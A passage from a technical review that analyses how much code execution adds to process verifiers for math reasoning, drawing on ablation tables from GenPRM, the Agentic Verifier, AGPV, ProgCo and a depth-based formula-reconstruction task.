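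Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models and could tell correct outputs from corrupted ones almost perfectly, even when the model had accepted both. Shifting the activations slightly in the direction associated with corrupted output lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%, but it lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 17% to 7%.

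Verify may work better with a real interpreter than it did in this experiment, where a second program returned numbers distorted by the same factor, so it could expose the problem but not supply the right answer. With a real interpreter, the fault usually lies in the program that the verifier wrote, and a program that takes a different approach may not repeat it. However, the second program has to test something different. For $\sqrt{x+6}=x$, solving the quadratic by another method would return −2 again, while substituting −2 into the original equation would rule it out.

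## How much of the gain comes from the tool

GenPRM, the Agentic Verifier and AGPV all include ablations that remove the tool check and measure how much worse the system gets. Removing it lowered performance by a fraction of a point to ten points, depending on what remained in the system and what the experiment measured.

### GenPRM with parts removed

Zhao and colleagues trained four versions of the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM. One learned only to answer Yes or No, one to write critiques, one to write programs, and one to write both. They also tested the full version with parts removed, by stopping it after the critique, skipping the critique, or not running the programs it wrote. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench with Maj@8.

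| Trained on | Writes at test time | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No only | Nothing | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Programs | Program, no execution | 67.0 | 70.8 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| Programs | Program, with execution | 70.6 | 76.6 | 67.3 | 63.9 | 69.6 |
| Critiques | Critique | 76.4 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 78.8 |
| Both | Program, no execution | 60.1 | 66.7 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 61.5 |
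| Both | Program, with execution | 61.3 | 74.7 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 66.5 |
| Both | Critique | 78.8 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 79.3 |
| Both | Critique and program, no execution | 81.0 | 85.1 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Both | Critique and program, with execution | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

The complete system gains 20.5 points over the version that writes nothing, and critiques alone account for 18.8 of those points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the critique and that code adds a further gain.

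How much the code adds depends on what is already there. Writing $F$ for the average F1 of a version with the listed parts,

$$F(\text{code}) - F(\text{neither}) = 69.6 - 60.0 = 9.6,$$

$$F(\text{critique and code}) - F(\text{critique}) = 80.5 - 78.8 = 1.7.$$

Running code adds 9.6 points to a verifier that otherwise only answers Yes or No, but only 1.7 to one that already writes critiques. Critiques also add less when the verifier already runs code, though they still add 10.9 points. The full system scores 7.9 points below the 88.4 it would reach if the two gains added up, because critiques and programs catch many of the same errors. For example, a careful critique and a program will both find that 17 × 24 is not 398.

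A ceiling effect could explain part of this, but not all of it. A verifier that scores 78.8 has fewer mistakes left to fix than one that scores 60.0, but code also fixes a smaller share of them. Code alone closes 24% of the gap between 60.0 and a perfect score, while code added after the critique closes only 8% of the gap between 78.8 and a perfect score.

A common way to divide a joint gain is to average each component's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, which economists call the Shapley value. This gives code 5.65 points and the critique 14.85. The split is fair, but for a developer deciding whether to add an interpreter to a verifier that already writes critiques, the relevant figure is the 1.7 points that code adds.

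In one of the paper's cases, a program corrects a critique. A solution replaces $\cos 86°$ with $\sin 2°$ instead of $\sin 4°$, and GenPRM's critique accepts this because it miscalculates 86 as 90 − 2. The program then compares the two values in SymPy and prints False, and the model identifies the conflict. The interpreter helped here, but another critique might well have done the subtraction correctly. With Maj@8 the verifier writes eight critiques, so voting may catch some of the errors that a program would otherwise catch. Zhao and colleagues report the ablation only with voting, so code may add more than 1.7 points when the verifier writes only one critique per step.

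Voting also accounts for 5.3 points of the 20.5-point gap between the first and last rows, because repeated readings don't help a verifier that only answers Yes or No.

### Training, writing and running

The table also lets us split the 1.7 points further, into three parts. The version trained only on critiques and the full version stopped after its critique both write only a critique at test time, so any difference between them comes from training. The second part comes from letting the full version write a program, and the third from letting the interpreter run it.

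| Change | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on programs as well as critiques | +2.4 | +2.1 | −1.8 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Writing a program after the critique | +2.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Running the program | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Total | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Running the code accounts for 0.6 points of the gain on average. It contributed nothing on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where code seems to help most. The gain there came from training on programs and writing them. The calculations are short enough that a model that has written the right expression can probably evaluate it unaided. Running the code helped most on Omni-MATH, where the calculations tend to be longer.

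On OlympiadBench, the version trained only on critiques beat the full system by 80.5 to 78.4. The full system trailed by 1.8 points even when it wrote no programs, so bad programs, or programs that test the wrong thing, don't explain most of the gap. Training on both formats may have made the model's critiques for hard problems slightly worse, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

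Any of the small gains could well be due to chance. A rough calculation from the number of solutions gives a standard error of one to two points for the F1 on one subset and just under one point for the average. Comparing two verifiers on the same solutions cancels some of this noise, but differences between training runs add more. Zhao and colleagues report no error bars. The 18.8-point gain from the critique is far larger than these standard errors. The 1.7-point gain from code is probably real but small, and the 0.6-point gain from running the code could be zero.

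### Without Python, the Agentic Verifier keeps most of its lead

Zhang and colleagues compared three verifiers at choosing one solution from 32, 64 or 128. The first is the base model, Qwen3-4B, acting as an ordinary critic. The other two are versions of the Agentic Verifier, one with Python and one without, and both work through their plan from both directions. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was right.

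| Verifier | MATH500, N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 | Gaokao2023, N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.60 | 72.60 | 72.40 | 52.20 | 51.42 | 51.94 |
| Agentic Verifier without Python | 73.20 | 76.00 | 77.40 | 51.95 | 54.52 | 55.06 |
| Agentic Verifier with Python | 73.80 | 76.20 | 79.00 | 54.54 | 55.06 | 57.40 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement comes from the structured procedure and that Python adds to it. With 128 solutions to choose from, Python accounts for 1.6 of the 6.6 points gained on MATH500 (24%) and about 2.3 of the 5.5 gained on Gaokao2023 (43%).

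The other columns give very different shares. With 64 solutions, Python accounts for 6% of the gain on MATH500 and 15% on Gaokao2023. With 32 solutions on Gaokao2023, it accounts for the whole gain, because the version without Python did no better than the base model. Such swings are unsurprising because the counts are small. Python adds three, one and eight solved problems on MATH500. The Gaokao2023 percentages fit a set of 385 problems, which makes the gains there ten, two and nine. Across all six comparisons combined, Python accounts for about a third of the improvement, though the comparisons aren't independent because they share problems and solutions.

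The version with Python also gained more than the version without it when the pool grew from 64 to 128 solutions. The gains were 2.8 and 1.4 points on MATH500, and 2.3 and 0.5 on Gaokao2023. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right, and the verifier will choose one of them if it gives it a high enough score. A tool that prevents a few false passes may therefore help more in a larger pool, but two sets of problems are too few to establish this.

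A third is a much larger share than GenPRM's 1.7 out of 20.5, but the two aren't directly comparable. GenPRM's baseline is a verifier that writes nothing, so its 20.5 includes the entire benefit of having a critique, while the base model here already reasons in words. The outcome measures also differ, and picking a right answer from a pool is only a rough measure of step-level accuracy, as the results on tables showed.

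### Tools in a loop that repairs solutions

The largest effect comes from AGPV, which checks the key claims in a solution and sends failures back for repair. Zou and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and ran each variant on the same 170 competition problems, starting from the same initial answers.

| Variant | Accuracy (%) | Model calls per problem | Tokens per problem (thousands) |
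|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGPV | 77.1 | 19.4 | 154 |
| Keeps the first verification plan throughout | 76.5 | 16.0 | 128 |
| Gives the repairer raw records instead of a summary | 75.9 | 16.3 | 193 |
| Continues past the first failed claim | 74.1 | 18.0 | 227 |
| Has no prompt to look for omissions | 72.4 | 16.3 | 198 |
| Checks the solution without listing claims first | 71.8 | 18.3 | 245 |
| Has no mathematical tools | 67.1 | 6.7 | 55 |

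Removing the tools lowered the score by 10 points, or 17 problems, almost twice the drop from any other change. The differences at the top of the table are only one or two problems and may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 17.

The tools' share of AGPV's total gain is harder to work out. DeepSeek had replaced the model between the main experiments and this one, and Zou and colleagues don't give the new version's accuracy before any correction. If it matched the older version's 52.9%, AGPV gained about 24 points in total, and roughly two-fifths of that came from the tools.

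The ablation measures corrected answers, not errors found. AGPV can use its tools both to check a solution and to repair it, and the ablation switched them off everywhere. In the circular-arrangement problem, the program that showed the count was wrong also printed the correct one. Such a program is less useful to a verifier that only outputs Yes or No than to a system that can also use the result.

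### What else changes with the tool

Removing a tool usually changes other things too, most visibly how much text the model writes. On MATH, GenPRM writes about 345 tokens per step, which comes to 2,800 for a whole solution and 22,000 when it reads the solution eight times, while the Yes-or-No version writes almost nothing. The Agentic Verifier also writes far more than its base model. AGPV used 154,000 tokens per problem with tools and 55,000 without them.

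Writing more text gives a verifier more chances to notice an error, with or without an interpreter. A fair test would give the version without tools the same budget for checking in words, but none of these ablations does. Zhao and colleagues could have given the critique-only GenPRM a few more readings to see whether that closed the 1.7-point gap. Zhang and colleagues compare a base model that reads each solution once with a verifier that reads it twice, in two directions, so even the gain from the structured procedure may come partly from the second reading.

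Forcing AGPV and its version without tools to use equal numbers of tokens would hide part of the tool's effect, though. When a program exposes an error, AGPV writes a diagnosis, repairs the solution and checks it again, all of which takes tokens. The version without tools probably stopped sooner because it flagged fewer errors, so the lack of a tool accounts for some of the 100,000-token difference. The other variants also show that more text doesn't guarantee better answers. Checking a solution without first listing its claims used 59% more tokens than full AGPV and solved nine fewer problems.

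The GenPRM versions in the upper part of the table were trained separately on different data, so their scores also reflect whatever else that training taught them. Switching off parts of one trained model avoids this problem but puts the model in a situation it never trained for. The full GenPRM learned to write a program after a critique. When Zhao and colleagues made it skip the critique, its executed programs reached only 66.5, against 69.6 for the version trained on programs alone, so this method overstates the value of the critique. The two methods agree fairly well on the value of code after a critique, at 1.7 points with separate training and 1.2 with the code switched off. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the Agentic Verifier without Python or only withheld the interpreter.

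In GenPRM, QwQ-32B also ran code while it labelled the training solutions. All four versions in the ablation learned from the resulting examples, including the one that answers Yes or No. The ablation therefore measures what code adds when the verifier writes it, but not whatever code contributed to the quality of the labels.

The last difficulty is that the scores come from single runs. Some of Zou and colleagues' other results show how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to the tool. They tested ProgCo, an earlier method in which the model writes a program to check its answer and has to work out the program's result itself, and ProgCo-Py, which adds a Python interpreter. The accuracies are percentages of the same 170 problems.

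| Model | ProgCo | ProgCo-Py | Python runs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58.2 | 62.4 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.2 | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 57.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 28.2 | 0.006 |

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the version with Python scored 2.3 points higher, although it ran Python only about once in 170 problems. The four extra right answers must have come from something else, such as a difference in the prompt or ordinary variation between runs. Qwen's gain of three answers is no larger, and neither are several of the Agentic Verifier's gains from Python. The DeepSeek models' gains of seven and twelve answers are more convincing. For Flash, however, Zou and colleagues estimate that ProgCo-Py used 17 million tokens per problem, about 300 times as many as ProgCo.

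### Writing a program and running it

Writing a program can help even if it is never run, because the model has to state exactly what it is checking. GenPRM's results partly separate this effect from the effect of running the program. When the model writes no critique, running the program adds 5.4 points for the version trained on programs and 5.0 for the version trained on both programs and critiques. When the model writes a critique first, running the program adds 0.6 points.

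Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested the difference directly in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, using models that solve problems rather than verify solutions. "OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the problems in a model's training data. The models must reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. The formula adds up terms that are each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Each term is the product of a switch, $a$, and several data bits, $v$.

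In a smaller version of the problem, the first term is $a_1v_1v_2$ and the next has the form $a_2v_iv_j$, with $i$ and $j$ unknown. The model gets rows of inputs with the formula's output, and $a_2$ is 1 in every row.

- In one row, $a_1=1$, the data bits are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the output is 0. The known term equals 1, so the next term must also be 1 to make the total even. Its two data bits are therefore among $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_4$.
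- In another row, $a_1=0$, the data bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, and the output is 1. The known term equals 0, so the next term is again 1, and its data bits are among $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_4$.

Only $v_1$ and $v_4$ fit both rows, so the next term is $a_2v_1v_4$.

The real task uses 32 rows and 12 data bits, and each term is a product of three bits, which leaves 220 possible answers at every step. The difficulty comes from the number of known terms, which Koplow and colleagues call the depth. The model has to work out every known term in each row before it can learn anything about the next term. Because half the switches are off on average, this takes about 240 products at depth 15 and 4,000 at depth 255. The individual steps don't get harder as the depth grows, but there are more of them, and one mistake can spoil a row.

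Two strong commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, gave these results without and with a code tool:

| Depth | Sol, no tool | Sol, tool | Opus, no tool | Opus, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Smaller Qwen models failed much earlier. Without tools, both a 4-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model were close to guessing at depth 31.

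The execution-control experiment measured what the tool contributed to the success of those two Qwen models. Each model first solved a step at depth 31 with the interpreter. Koplow and colleagues then left the whole exchange in its context, including the working program and its output, told it that it could no longer run code, and gave it fresh rows for the next step. The model could answer and then revise up to three times. Guessing would be right 0.45% of the time. Over 500 trials, the smaller model was right 0.2% of the time on its first attempt and never on its last, while the larger one stayed at 0.4%.

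Seeing a correct program therefore didn't help here, and neither did the chance to reconsider. The models needed the interpreter to carry out the calculation. Extra text doesn't explain the gain either. At depth 31, the largest increase in average token count from tool use was about 35%, for the 4-billion-parameter models. The 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with the tool because the program replaced a long calculation in words.

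A second test varied the number of runs. At depth 127, one run was often enough for the larger model, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running its program, reading the result and fixing the code. Execution feedback also helps a weak model debug its program.

The experiment is limited as evidence about verifiers. Koplow and colleagues designed the task to consist almost entirely of long mechanical work, and the Qwen models were already at the level of guessing without tools, so a program they couldn't run was unlikely to help much. A verifier also has less work to do when a proposed next term is wrong, because it can reject the term as soon as it finds one row that contradicts it, which may take a small fraction of the calculations. To accept a right term with confidence, it still has to work through most of the rows.

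### Where the tool should matter most

The number of extra errors that a tool check catches is roughly the product of three rates: the share of errors that a program can test, the share of those that the critique misses, and the chance that the verifier writes a program that exposes them. False alarms from the programs reduce the benefit. The gain should therefore be small when steps are short and the critic is competent, and GenPRM's 1.7 points fit this. It should be larger when steps involve long calculations or data lookups, or when the critic is weak.

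The evidence that the tool itself helps is clearest for long calculations. The formula task is an extreme case, and AGPV's competition problems are more ordinary examples. One problem asks for every possible remainder when the whole-number part of $n!/((n+1)(n+2))$ is divided by 32, for positive integers $n$. No critic can work out many such factorials in words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed six remainders, AGPV's program found the missing ten, and the final list of 16 was correct.

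The same problem also illustrates the third rate. When Qwen3.6-35B attempted it, AGPV's program tried $n$ from 1 to 50 and added four remainders to the list. A second check covered the same range and passed the new list. The interpreter ran both checks correctly, but the list was still missing five remainders, including 28, which occurs at $n=51$.

Running GenPRM's programs helped more on Omni-MATH than on the other ProcessBench subsets, which fits the pattern, but the difference could be noise. Stronger evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' 2023 experiments with GPT-4, in which checking answers in code helped far more in number theory than in prealgebra.

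As expected, code also helps more when a check requires looking up data. It improved a critic's verdicts far more on tables, and on scientific steps about molecules and proteins, than on ProcessBench. For the tables and scientific steps, the program supplies facts that the critic can't reliably get by reading alone.

The evidence on weak critics is more mixed. In GenPRM, code adds 9.6 points to a verifier with no critique and 1.7 to one with a critique. On tables, the 32B verifier gained less from code than the 7B one. A strong critic can also make up for the lack of a tool, as QwQ-32B does on ProcessBench. These results suggest that tool checks will matter less as critics improve.

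Two of the 2026 results suggest the opposite. AGPV lost ten points without its tools, even though it ran on a recent DeepSeek model, and Opus 4.8 went from 0 to 98% at depth 255 once it could run code. Neither is a clean test of a strong critic. The DeepSeek model had its reasoning mode switched off, which probably made its checks in words worse, and Opus was solving a problem rather than judging a solution. MATH-VF's lead over the same model without tools also includes the effect of the translation, so it isn't a clean measure of the tools' effect either.

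The gain from the tool seems to depend on how strong the critic is relative to the difficulty of the calculation. Sol needed no tool at depth 15 but was nearly useless without one at depth 127. A better critic can check deeper calculations before it starts to miss errors, but it still needs a program for steps beyond that point.

At the other end, a verifier can be too weak to benefit from tools, because it has to write a program that tests the right claim and runs without crashing. In experiments by Koplow and colleagues, tools made small Qwen models without a reasoning mode more accurate, but their accuracy still fell as the depth grew. The 30-billion-parameter reasoning model stayed close to perfect.
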